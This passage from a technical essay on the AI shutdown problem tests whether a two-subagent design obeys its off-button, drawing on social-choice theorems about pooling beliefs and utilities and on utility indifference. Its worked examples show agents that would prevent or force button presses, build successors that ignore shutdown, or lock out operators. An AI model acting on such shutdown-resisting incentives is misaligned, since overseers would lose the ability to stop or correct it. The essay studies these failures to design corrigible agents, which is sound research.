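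A dictatorship also remains possible. A whole that gives a weight of 1 to the task subagent's beliefs and utilities and 0 to the other subagent's satisfies the condition. So does a whole that combines one subagent's beliefs with the other's goals. Gilboa and colleagues' theorem shows only that a whole need not ignore anyone, and they acknowledge that ruling out dictators takes stronger conditions. They still consider the result encouraging, because an impossibility theorem might give a government an excuse to ignore minorities.

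Applying strong Pareto to lotteries makes the utility weights positive when the members' utilities are independent, as the button subagents' are. For beliefs, one can require the whole to consider one event more likely than another whenever every member does. Mongin proved that, under Savage's axioms, this requirement is equivalent to averaging the members' probabilities with nonnegative weights, which statisticians call linear pooling. Gilboa and colleagues suggested in 2001 that equal weights might be natural for beliefs, since probabilities, unlike utilities, share a common scale.

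*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) derives equal weights for members' beliefs and for their utilities. It looks for a single rule that covers every possible combination of preferences in a group of at least three members. Its main axiom concerns a member who is at first indifferent between all acts and then acquires preferences. If the group was indifferent between two acts before this change, it must now adopt the member's preference between them. But the axiom applies only if the member's new beliefs and the group's earlier beliefs give the acts' outcomes the same probabilities.

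Brandl defends this restriction with an example that resembles the button contract. One agent gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.1. One act gives each agent its favourite outcome in the state it thinks more likely, and is worth 0.9 to both. The alternative is a middling outcome worth 0.9 to the first agent and 0.8 to the second. If the agents shared any probability for state 1 between 0.2 and 0.9, both would prefer the middling outcome. Brandl concludes that the whole should not have to favour the first act just because the second agent prefers it and the first is indifferent.

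Only one rule satisfies this axiom and five others, including one that requires equal treatment of all members. Under this rule, the whole averages the beliefs of all members who care about anything, rescales each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds up the rescaled utilities. Without the equal-treatment axiom, the weights can differ between members but are still positive. The rule can be applied to the button by adding a third subagent that is indifferent to everything. The whole then gives a press a probability of one half and maximises u1 + u2, up to scale.

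### The pooled agent ignores the button

The theorem implies that an expected-utility maximiser that meets the restricted condition must have a single mixture of u1 and u2 as its utility function. Suppose the utility weights are positive and sum to 1, and let p be the belief weight of the shutdown subagent. Since that subagent is certain of a press and the other is certain of no press, p is also the probability that the whole agent assigns to a press.

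| Plan | Equal utility weights | Weights of 0.8 on u1 and 0.2 on u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 5 | 8 |
| Always shut down | 5 | 2 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 |
| Button contract | 5 | 8 − 6p |
| Default | 2 | 2 |

With equal weights, the agent chooses the compromise whether or not the button is pressed. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it continues in both cases. No value of p makes the contract better than every other plan, which was also true when the subagents shared their beliefs.

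The agent's goals no longer conflict with having a button. It gains nothing by disabling the button or forcing a press, because it would act the same way afterwards. But it also has no reason to keep the button or its sensor working. The restricted condition has removed a spurious agreement that the designers wanted.

The probability p is harder to interpret. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* suggests that it mostly reflects bargaining power, which is literally true of the pooled agent. The condition allows any p from 0 to 1 because the subagents disagree completely about the button. But it requires the pooled agent to treat the button as unrelated to the dial, since both subagents do.

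For the same reason, the pooled agent treats a press as an event from outside the world. Let H again be the event that the operators decide to press the button, to which both subagents give a probability of 0.3. The pooled probability that H holds and the button is pressed is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.3 = 0.3p.

This is the product of the pooled probabilities of H and of a press, so the whole agent treats them as independent. If p is 0.5, the agent still assigns probability 0.5 to a press after it learns that the operators have decided to press the button.

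The agent also still buys the two tickets that always lose money, though the restricted condition doesn't require it to. The task subagent expects a 0.3 chance of gaining 8, while the shutdown subagent expects a 0.7 chance of gaining 4, so the pair is not a lottery. But the pooled agent values the pair at 1, as both subagents do, and buys it.

With slightly different tickets, the agent loses because of an agreement that the condition does count. Suppose the operators are as likely to decide to press the button as not, and the tickets still pay 10 but now cost 4 each. Each subagent then expects an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 4, so buying the pair is a lottery, and both subagents want it. Any whole with positive utility weights must want it too. The agent wins only if the button doesn't match the operators' decision. Both subagents give that a probability of one half, but it never happens,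 so the agent loses 4 every time.

The condition requires the members' probabilities to be the same, but not to be right. Pooling can't correct an error that all the members share, because a weighted average of identical numbers is that same number. In the version with several chances to press, if a designer left out the subagent for the second chance, the whole, like its members, would give a first press at that time a probability of 0.

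Pivato and Tchouante object more generally to using one theorem to settle both beliefs and goals. They argue that what a group should believe is an epistemic question and how it should weigh its members' interests is an ethical one, so there is no reason to expect the same condition to settle both. In the button case, the designer can choose p freely, so p settles neither question.

### Recording the button in the outcome

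A designer could object that the example describes outcomes too coarsely. The operators want the agent to continue while nobody has pressed the button, but continuing after a press is a failure, so perhaps these should count as different outcomes. Mongin and Pivato think it can be reasonable for a society to weigh its members differently depending on which state occurs, and a more detailed list of outcomes would allow this.

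But the choice of outcomes also affects what counts as a lottery. If every outcome includes the button's position, the task subagent expects only outcomes labelled "unpressed" and the shutdown subagent expects only outcomes labelled "pressed", so they disagree about the outcome probabilities of every plan the agent could carry out, including the compromise and the default. None of these plans is then a lottery, and the restricted condition does not apply to them. It would even allow the whole agent to prefer the default to the compromise when both subagents prefer the compromise.

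The theorem avoids this gap by assuming, as Savage did, that every function from states to outcomes is an act. One such act leads to "continuing while unpressed" even in states where the button is pressed. Nobody could carry out this act, but it counts as a lottery because both subagents are certain of its outcome. With enough of these impossible acts, the theorem applies again. The designer then has to specify how much each subagent values every labelled outcome, including those it believes will never happen.

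Suppose the designer lets u1 count only in outcomes labelled "unpressed" and u2 only in those labelled "pressed", with a value of 0 otherwise. With utility weights of k and 1 − k, the whole then values a plan at

(1 − p) × k × (u1 if unpressed) + p × (1 − k) × (u2 if pressed).

This agent chooses the button contract. When p and k are both one half, the contract is worth 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, the compromise is worth 3, and always continuing is worth 2.5. The agent satisfies the theorem and obeys its button.

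However, apart from a constant factor, the formula is the same as the one for Taylor's agent, and it has the same weakness. Without a veto, if a child that ignored the button did well enough on u1, the agent would build it. The designer has also written obedience into the utility functions, so the subagents' agreement no longer explains why the agent obeys.

The false assumption about the button still matters in this version. With k at 0.8, the agent gets 8 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. An agent with accurate beliefs would try to stop anyone from pressing it, but the pooled agent doesn't try because it inherits the assumption that nothing can affect the button.

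### Agreement from different information

Identical probabilities can be misleading even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, according to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, when beliefs are imprecise, spurious unanimity can arise even among members who consider the same set of probabilities. This happened with the two ambiguity-averse button subagents, who preferred a coin toss to the contract for opposite reasons.

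Another problem affects precise beliefs too. Mongin had considered a rule even narrower than the restricted condition. It counts a shared preference only if the members agree on the relevant rankings of both probabilities and utilities. This rule excludes spurious unanimity and avoids the impossibility theorems, but he found it unconvincing because of examples like the following.

An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer sees neither ball. Let E be the event that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Each person tells only the observer how likely they think E is. Everyone knows these rules and the contents of the urn.

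Mongin gives no exact proportions, so suppose that 10% of the balls are white. Someone who draws a black ball thinks that the other person probably did too, and gives E a probability of 0.9. Someone who draws a white ball thinks that it is probably the only one, and gives E a probability of 0.1. There are three possible cases:

| Balls drawn | Chance of this case | Probabilities given to E | Equal-weight average | Did E happen? |
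|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 0.81 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| One white | 0.18 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | No |
| Both white | 0.01 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

In the last case, both people would rather bet against E than on it. They have the same probabilities and both want only to win, so the bets are lotteries and the restricted condition tells the observer to prefer the bet against E. Yet the observer can work out from the two answers that both balls were white, which means this bet is certain to lose. The observer can also determine whether E happened in the other two cases, but averaging the two people's probabilities never gives the correct probability of 0 or 1.

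The problem depends on the two people not talking to each other. If they exchanged their probabilities, each would realise that the other had drawn a white ball, and both would raise their probability of E to 1. The observer could then safely follow them. Mongin suspected that in more complicated cases no fixed number of exchanges would be enough.

Mongin and Pivato later named this problem *complementary ignorance*, because each person lacks information that the other has. In their example, someone draws a card from a deck with one joker. The card has a 0.49 probability of being red, 0.49 of being black, and 0.02 of being the joker. Alice privately learns that the card is not black, and Bob privately learns that it is not red. Each now gives the joker a probability of about 0.04, so both would rather bet on an ordinary card, even though their combined information implies that the card is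 the joker.

Defenders of the restricted condition could reply that it should apply only to *priors*, the probabilities people hold before they receive any private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that the distinction between priors and later beliefs is partly conventional, since what counts as background knowledge in one setting is new information in another. The beliefs that matter for policy nearly always reflect some evidence already.

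Even when everyone receives the same information, the result of averaging depends on whether one averages before or after updating. The two observers in an earlier example assigned probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to a button press before they saw the operator reach towards the button, and about 0.69 and 0.99 afterwards. The average of their new probabilities is 0.84. Averaging their original probabilities gives 0.5, and updating that on the same evidence gives 0.95. Geometric pooling, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, avoids this inconsistency.

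Pivato and Tchouante point out that an observer who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted condition can often also detect their private information. For example, Alice gives black cards probability 0 and Bob gives red cards probability 0, so an observer who rules out everything either has ruled out is left with the joker.

This method fails for the button subagents. The task subagent rules out "pressed" and the shutdown subagent rules out "unpressed", so no possibility is left. Their zero probabilities contain no information to combine, because the designer assigned them and neither subagent has seen any evidence about the button. Mongin and Pivato suggest that a group's beliefs should depend on where its members' beliefs came from and what justifies them. By that standard, the subagents' assumptions about the button should not influence what the whole agent believes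 about it.

Complementary ignorance could still arise on other matters. In Wentworth and Lorell's design, both subagents plan with the same observations, so neither knows anything that the other doesn't. An engineer might instead connect them to different sensors. Suppose a machine breaks down because of a faulty pump (probability 0.49), a faulty valve (0.49) or a leak (0.02). One subagent's sensors show that the pump is fine, and the other's show that the valve is fine. Each then gives a leak a probability of only about 0.04, so both might agree not to look for one, even though their readings together imply that there is a leak. They could avoid this mistake by sharing their readings, but a subagent can sometimes negotiate better terms by withholding information. The engineer would do better to give both subagents all the readings before asking what they agree on.

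## Other tests for agreements that should count

The restricted Pareto condition discards the button contract, but it can require the agent to buy tickets that always lose money. Economists have proposed several other ways to separate sound agreements from spurious ones. Some test whether the members would still agree if they shared a belief, while others change how the group combines its beliefs.

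### One belief that everyone could share

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) describes Agnes, a computer scientist whose start-up will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it will succeed with probability 0.9, but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts the probability at 0.3. He doesn't mind risk, so he offers the million in return for half the profit. The restricted condition doesn't apply to their agreement because they disagree about the odds. But both would still want the deal if they both believed 0.9 or both believed 0.3, so their agreement doesn't depend on their different beliefs.

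An act f *no-betting Pareto dominates* an act g if it meets two conditions:

1. Every member affected by the choice strictly prefers f to g, judging by its own beliefs.
2. There is at least one probability assignment under which all the affected members would strictly prefer f if they shared it.

A member is affected if, in at least one state, it cares which act the group chooses, even if it considers that state impossible. The shared belief can be one that no member holds.

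Both button subagents would prefer the button contract to the default if they shared any press probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so the contract passes the test when compared with the default. It fails when compared with the compromise, because no shared probability would make both subagents prefer the contract.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second condition can be stated without probabilities. It holds exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected members, the weighted sum of their utilities is higher under f than under g in at least one state. Their proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, an opponent picks an affected member, and the first player receives that member's gain from f over g. A shared belief under which every affected member prefers f is a random choice of state that gives the first player a positive expected payoff whichever member the opponent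 picks. By the minimax theorem, such a belief exists if and only if, for every random choice of member, with the weights as probabilities, some state gives the first player a positive expected payoff.

With equal weights on u1 and u2, the compromise totals 12 and the contract totals 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so the contract fails. No plan built from the four outcomes can total more than 12, so none dominates the compromise. But the compromise doesn't dominate the contract, because both subagents prefer the contract. The no-betting condition removes some of the rankings that the Pareto principle requires and never adds any. An agent that followed only this condition could choose either the compromise or the contract.

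The two losing tickets pass because both subagents can share the belief that the button is independent of the operators' decision. That belief is false, but it can still justify the bad purchase because the condition doesn't require the supporting belief to be true, or even plausible. Gilboa and colleagues allow any belief because a disagreement shows that at least one person is wrong, and everyone might be.

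The condition gives the opposite result if the outsider who sells the tickets counts as a party. Whatever the agent gains, the outsider loses, so if both value money in proportion to its amount, no shared belief can make both expect a profit. Gilboa and colleagues prove more generally that a pure bet, which only redistributes money among people who faced no risk beforehand, never passes. A designer could therefore rule out the ticket purchases by applying the condition to the agent's trades with other people as well as to agreements among its subagents.

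### States that nobody believes in

Because the shared belief can be anything, it can rely on a state that all the members rule out. Gilboa and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the button. Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income, and can exchange them for a joint investment:

| | Abigail | Bart |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 3 |
| State 3 | 4 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. If these were the only states, the agreement would fail the test, because no shared probability would give both more than 2. But if all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3. The investment therefore passes because of a third state that neither believes in.

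The defence is that two people who are certain of incompatible things may also be wrong about what they both rule out. But whether an act passes then depends on which impossible states the modeller lists. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that an act would pass if the modeller added a state in which it brings everyone eternal bliss. Suppose the designer added a third button position that both subagents consider impossible, in which the contract would be worth 12 to each. A shared belief that gave this position a probability of 0.2 and the real positions 0.4 each would make the contract worth 0.2 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, which is more than the compromise.

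Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, closes this gap by requiring the shared belief to match the members' beliefs wherever they all agree. In Qu's example, Alice and Bob bet on the contents of a pillow. If it contains rare goose down, they sell it and both make money. The bet would be attractive to both under a shared belief that goose down has a probability of 0.7, but Qu rules out that belief because Alice and Bob agree that the probability is 0.1. Under any shared belief that gives goose down a probability of 0.1, at least one of them expects to lose.

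Qu's condition also rules out the extra button position, since both subagents give it a probability of 0. But the tickets still meet the condition, because the subagents agree there is a 0.3 probability that the operators will decide to press, and the false belief in independence is consistent with that.

### Testing every belief in the group

A stricter approach uses all the members' beliefs instead of searching for one that works. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a simpler bet about a pillow. Joe thinks the probability that it contains natural down is 0.9, and Bob thinks it is 0.1. The loser will pay the winner $100, and the winner will spend $50 replacing the pillow, which they have to cut open to check. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they lose $50 whoever is right.

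Their *belief-neutral* criterion treats every weighted average of the members' beliefs as reasonable. In one version, the planner chooses weights for the members' utilities, and one option is superior to another if its expected weighted total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. In the button example, the reasonable beliefs include every probability from 0 to 1 that the button is pressed. With a weight of 1 on each utility, the compromise is superior to the contract because its total is 12 instead of 10 whether or not the button is pressed. With weights of 0.8 on u1 and 0.2 on u2, the compromise is worth 6, while the contract is worth 8 if the button is unpressed and 2 if it is pressed. Neither option is then superior.

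The second version doesn't require the planner to choose weights. An option is inefficient if, for each reasonable belief, some alternative makes at least one member better off and none worse off. The alternative can differ between beliefs. If the subagents assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the button being pressed, the contract is inefficient. If both use 0.1, for instance, the contract is worth 9 to the task subagent and 1 to the shutdown subagent, while a lottery that continues with probability 0.8 and otherwise compromises is worth 9.2 and 1.2. For the original, fully certain subagents, the reasonable beliefs also include certainty. If the button is certain to stay unpressed, the contract amounts to continuing, and no alternative improves on that without hurting the task subagent. For these subagents, the contract is therefore neither efficient nor inefficient, but the compromise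 is efficient under every belief.

Unlike the no-betting condition, this criterion can therefore favour an option that no member prefers. Brunnermeier and colleagues justify this by assuming that the planner knows some members' beliefs are distorted but doesn't know the truth. That assumption fits the button case well, because the designer knows that one subagent is always wrong. But the criterion then favours the compromise, which makes the agent ignore the button.

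The criterion also recommends buying the tickets. Under every weighted average of the subagents' beliefs, the button is independent of the operators' decision, so the pair is worth 1 to each subagent. Brunnermeier and colleagues concede that their standard set of beliefs can miss mistakes that everybody shares, and they let a planner with better knowledge change the set. If the designer added the true belief, under which the tickets lose 3.2 on average, the criterion would neither recommend nor reject the purchase. It would reject the purchase only if the designer also removed the subagents' own beliefs from the set.

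Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, apply the Pareto principle only to *belief-proof* agreements. As *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* states the condition, if every member would find f at least as good as g under every member's beliefs, not just their own, the whole must too. Agnes and Barry's deal meets this condition, but the button contract doesn't, even when compared with the default, because the task subagent would expect 0 from the contract if it held the shutdown subagent's belief.

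The table compares the verdicts for the original subagents.

| Test | Contract over default | Contract over compromise | Tickets over no tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-betting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belief-consistent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belief-neutral, equal weights | Yes | No, the reverse | Yes |
| Belief-proof | No | No | Yes |

Billot and Qu prove that their condition is equivalent to averaging the members' utilities and beliefs separately. It therefore leads to the same kind of pooled agent as the restricted Pareto condition.

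### Agreement about distant decimal places

Pivato and Tchouante look for events on which people nearly agree however much their beliefs differ. Suppose a dial stops at a number x between 0 and 1. Alice thinks low numbers are likelier, with a probability density of 2(1 − x), and Bob thinks high numbers are likelier, with a density of 2x. In this illustration, they give the following probabilities that a digit of the number is between 0 and 4:

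| Decimal place | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Third | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |

They disagree strongly about the first digit but hardly at all about the third. Any two people whose densities are continuous will nearly agree about digits far enough along the decimal expansion. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why people can assign probabilities to a roulette wheel's results without understanding exactly how the wheel produces them. The economist Mark Machina later called it *almost-objective uncertainty*.

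Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to members' limiting preferences as acts depend on later and later digits, or on similar events in other settings. They prove that the whole satisfies this principle if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The principle does not constrain the whole's beliefs. A separate principle covers acts with only two possible outcomes, where all members agree on how to rank those outcomes. If the members maximise expected utility, this second principle makes the whole's beliefs a weighted average of theirs. A designer can accept the first principle without the second.

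In the button example, the whole agent can therefore have accurate beliefs even though neither subagent does. It can know that the button follows the operators' decision, expect to lose 3.2 on the tickets, and so refuse them.

The agent still won't carry out the button contract. The principle doesn't apply to the contract, because the subagents don't agree about the button however many digits of the dial the agent consults. The agent must also maximise a fixed mixture of u1 and u2, and the contract isn't its best plan at any press probability. The designer could make the agent obey by recording the button's position in the outcomes. But correcting the shared error would then bring back the motive to influence the press, which the error was meant to remove, and the agent might act on it.

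### Multiplying beliefs

The other principles allow linear pooling. *Geometric pooling* multiplies the members' beliefs instead of averaging them. For two members, it makes the probability of each state s proportional to

P1(s)^β × P2(s)^(1 − β),

where β is the weight on member 1's beliefs. Dividing by the total over all states makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows the advantage of this rule with a new version of the duel. The first man may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or the second may have a better weapon. The first man wins only if he is stronger. Both men then learn that the weapons are equal. The table gives their probabilities and the group's, with equal weights.

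| | First stronger | Second stronger | Better weapon | First stronger, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Second man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Geometric pool | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

The last column pools the men's updated beliefs. If the group instead pooled their original beliefs linearly and then updated by Bayes' rule, it would get 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, rather than 0.72. Using the average of the men's utilities, a duel is worth about 0.08 to the group at a probability of 0.83 and −0.19 at 0.72. The group would therefore plan to approve the duel if the weapons proved equal, then reject it on learning that they were. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 whether the group pools or updates first.

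Pooling before or after updating gives the same result because evidence multiplies each member's probability for a state s by the same likelihood L(s), before rescaling. In the pool, these factors combine to L(s)^β × L(s)^(1 − β) = L(s), which is the factor Bayes' rule would apply to the pooled probability. The two observers gave a button press probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 before seeing the operator reach towards the button. With equal weights, the geometric pool gives a probability of 0.95 after the reach, in either order.

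Dietrich proves that a group must combine beliefs geometrically and utilities linearly if it updates by Bayes' rule, its preferences change continuously with its members', and it satisfies a very weak form of Pareto indifference. This *minimal Pareto* condition applies only when the members agree on the probability of every event, not just those that affect the choice.

This further restriction is there because an agreed probability can itself rest on conflicting beliefs. In Dietrich's example, everyone thinks Brexit will harm the British economy. Some think so because they believe government advisers predicted harm and were right, and others because they believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich calls a preference based on such a belief *indirectly spurious*. The even-odds version of the tickets has the same feature. Both subagents give a probability of one half to a mismatch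 between the button and the operators' decision, but to the task subagent a mismatch means the operators decide to press, while to the shutdown subagent it means they decide not to.

Geometric pooling is undefined for the original button subagents. One gives "pressed" a probability of 0 and the other gives "unpressed" a probability of 0, so if both beliefs have positive weight, the product for each state is 0 and rescaling would require dividing 0 by 0. Giving one subagent all the weight avoids this, but makes it a dictator over the whole's beliefs. Dietrich's theorem excludes cases like the button example by assuming that at least one state is not ruled out by any member. It also excludes models with exactly two states, where linear pooling can satisfy the same conditions.

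Making the subagents slightly less certain doesn't give a natural answer. If each assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the button position the other expects, an equally weighted pool gives a press a probability of one half. If the task subagent lowers its probability of a press to 1 in 100 million, the pooled probability falls to about 0.01. The result depends on tiny differences between two practically certain beliefs. Whatever the pooled probability is, the whole agent still has a fixed mixture of u1 and u2 and ignores the button.

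Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the order of pooling and updating can reasonably matter. Suppose Alice gives probability 0.9 to no disease outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild. Someone who sees only their new opinions might trust them equally, but knowing their original opinions gives a reason to trust Alice less, because she thought an outbreak unlikely.

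Linear pooling followed by updating takes this into account. With equal weights, the pool gives a mild outbreak a probability of 0.05 and a severe one 0.5, which become about 0.09 and 0.91 after the news. Alice's beliefs lose influence because she predicted badly. Under Critch and Russell's weight-shifting rule, her goals would lose influence too. Yang proposes that the order of pooling and updating should be irrelevant only if the experts gave the same probabilities to all the states that the news rules out. This condition, together with unanimity conditions and a standard consistency axiom, supports linear pooling. Requiring the order never to matter leads to a dictator if experts may hold beliefs as far apart as Alice's and Bob's.

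A group could also let its members persuade each other before it combines their preferences. *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (Billot and Qu, 2022) models members who repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of everyone's, where the weights reflect their confidence in each member. Suppose the task subagent weights both subagents' beliefs equally, while the shutdown subagent gives the task subagent's belief a weight of 1/4 and its own 3/4. After enough rounds, both assign a probability of 2/3 to a press. The task subagent then values the contract at only 3.3 and prefers the compromise, so deliberation would end the agreement that makes the agent obey its button.

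### Subagents with sets of beliefs

Some subagents have a set of probabilities and rank two acts only when every probability in the set gives the same answer. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proved that, under the full Pareto principle, such subagents can all have positive weight only if their sets overlap. They also proposed a *common-taste* version of the principle, which applies only when all subagents rank the possible outcomes in the same order. Under this version, the whole's utilities must be a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, and every probability in the whole's set must be a weighted average of probabilities from the subagents' sets.

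This limits what the whole may believe, but lets it discard many of its members' doubts. Suppose a reform is worth 30 to both Ann and Bob in one state and −70 in the other, while the status quo is worth 0. The reform is at least as good as the status quo only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann considers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob considers 0.2 to 0.3, so neither judges the reform to be at least as good. Yet the common-taste principle would let the whole adopt 0.8 as its only probability and choose the reform.

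In December 2025, Kurata and Nakamura proposed a further principle in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* to prevent this. If no member finds one act at least as good as another, the whole must not either. Applied to all acts, this is even more restrictive than the Pareto principle. Suppose that Ann and Bob now both consider probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, and that the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in the first state, and the reverse in the second. Each considers a probability at which the reform is worth 10 to them, so neither finds the status quo at least as good. But the average of their utilities is −20 in both states, so a whole that weighs them equally must prefer the status quo, which the principle forbids. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if the members' tastes are diverse, a whole that follows the principle for all acts can give positive weight to several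 members only if those members all have the same single probability.

Limiting this principle to common tastes removes the conflict. If one probability is then picked from each member's set, the whole's set must contain some weighted average of them. In the first reform example, picking 0.6 and 0.3 means that the whole's set must contain at least one probability from 0.3 to 0.6. Any probability in every member's set must also be in the whole's set.

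Each button subagent assigns a single probability to a press, either 0 or 1, so the two common-taste principles allow the whole to consider any set of probabilities between 0 and 1. The principles don't count the subagents' agreement on the contract, because the subagents rank continuing and shutting down in opposite orders. A larger set of probabilities doesn't help the whole obey the button either, because the whole's fixed mixture of u1 and u2 ranks the outcomes the same way whether or not the button is pressed.

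Making the whole agent cautious doesn't help either. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), a society considers only weighted averages of its members' probabilities, so it adds no ambiguity beyond their disagreement. Suppose the whole agent considered all such averages and judged each plan by its worst case. With a weight of k on u1 and 1 − k on u2, the contract would be worth the smaller of 10k and 10(1 − k), which is never more than 5, while the compromise is always worth 6.

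The tickets can still cause trouble under common tastes. If the agent has already committed to the compromise, the tickets change only how much money it has, and both subagents want more. The Pareto principle then applies to the purchase, which is favorable under every average of the subagents' beliefs.

### When all the pooled subagents gain

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study a different kind of unanimity in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what the subagent predicts and what it favours. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because most neural networks are trained to give a high log-probability to their training data.

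A subagent benefits from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the group's pooled distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can't benefit some members without harming others. They compare linear pooling to making a random member dictator, which can be very bad for the rest. Geometric pooling has the same limitation when two subagents with different distributions face only two outcomes, but with three or more outcomes it can benefit every member.

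For example, two subagents might both give outcome A a probability of 0.98, while the first gives B 0.015 and C 0.005 and the second gives B 0.005 and C 0.015. An equally weighted geometric pool gives A about 0.983 and the others about 0.009 each. Pooling moves probability away from the outcomes on which the subagents disagree and towards the one they both favour. The expected value of each subagent's own log-probability therefore rises from about −0.109 under its own distribution to about −0.102 under the pool. Both subagents can't gain in this way when there are only two outcomes, because there is no third one for both to favour.

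In some groups of subagents, no choice of weights lets every member benefit. Lee and colleagues also show that a subagent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, so a designer who checked only the top level could miss a conflict further down.

These theorems assume that every subagent gives every outcome a positive probability, so they don't cover the original button subagents. They also treat what a subagent predicts and what it wants as the same thing. The shutdown design depends on separating the two, because the task subagent is certain that the button will stay unpressed but has no preference about the button's position.

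## What the results mean for building a corrigible agent

The button contract makes the agent obey its off-switch, but the assumptions behind it also lead the agent to buy tickets that always lose money, lock out its operators, and miss presses that no subagent expects. A designer could try to keep the obedience without these failures by changing what the subagents assume or trade, or by not using subagents at all.

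### Writing the switch into the agent

The designers already know which deal they want the subagents to reach, so they could skip the bargaining and build one agent that has accurate beliefs and maximises u1 if the button is unpressed and u2 if it is pressed. This agent refuses the losing tickets because it knows that whether the button is pressed depends on the operators' decision. It also doesn't rule out any press time.

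However, the agent also knows that its actions can affect the button. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 if the button is unpressed and 5 if it is pressed, and the operators will press it with probability 0.3. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. Preventing the press guarantees 10, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to do it. Multiplying u2 by four reverses the incentive. The best outcome after a press is then worth 20, and the agent would give up as much as 7 to force one.

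In the original example, both outcomes are worth 10, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this balance is easily upset. If the agent found a way to get 12 on u1, it would give up as much as 0.6 to prevent a press.

Thornley's theorem about such agents assumes that it doesn't matter to them in itself whether they have tried to manipulate the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions this assumption for agents that people have asked to stop. It describes a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. In the button example, an agent with a similar dislike of defying requests would leave the button alone if defiance lowered its utility by more than 5. A request to stop is also evidence, since the people making it may have noticed a danger that the agent missed.

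In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) considers this kind of aversion worth training but hard to make reliable. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user.

### Utility indifference

Another remedy is to compensate the agent for being shut down. Under *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015, the designer adds a correction to the agent's utility after a press. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define the correction in a way that amounts to

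E[u1 | unpressed] − E[u2 | pressed].

In the example, the correction is 10 − 5 = 5. The agent now expects a utility of 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to influence whether the button is pressed. The correction adjusts automatically if the designer rescales u2 or the agent finds a better way to do its task.

Unfortunately, the correction also cancels the agent's concern for u2 when the agent chooses its first action. Whatever that action does to u2, the correction sets the total after a press to E[u1 | unpressed], so the agent prepares as though nobody could press the button. If building a child that obeys the button gives a u1 of 9.9, and building one that ignores it gives 10, the correction makes those their values in both button states, and the agent builds the disobedient child. Because the correction uses ordinary conditioning, the agent also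 has the incentive, described earlier, to press its own button after bad news.

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference can still produce safe behaviour under certain conditions, including that the agent's first action leaves it able to shut down and leaves people able to recognise when they should ask for a shutdown. The correction itself does not guarantee either of these conditions.

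In the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a reader argued that Koen Holtman had solved these problems in 2019 with a refined correction, and cited a simulation in which the agent didn't build children that resist shutdown. Wentworth thought the agent would still prefer such children, because it values only u1 until the shutdown button is pressed. The two didn't settle the matter. Thornley shares Wentworth's concern that Holtman's agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. He adds that they would make long-term investments even when an early shutdown is extremely likely.

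### Adding a subagent with accurate beliefs

The subagent Wentworth suggested, which has accurate beliefs, would work alongside the original ones. It doesn't care what the agent does and only tries to make money by betting against the others.

This could stop the loss on the tickets. The accurate subagent knows that neither ticket can pay out, so it can offer the same pair for slightly less than the outsider charges. The others buy from it, so the money stays inside the agent.

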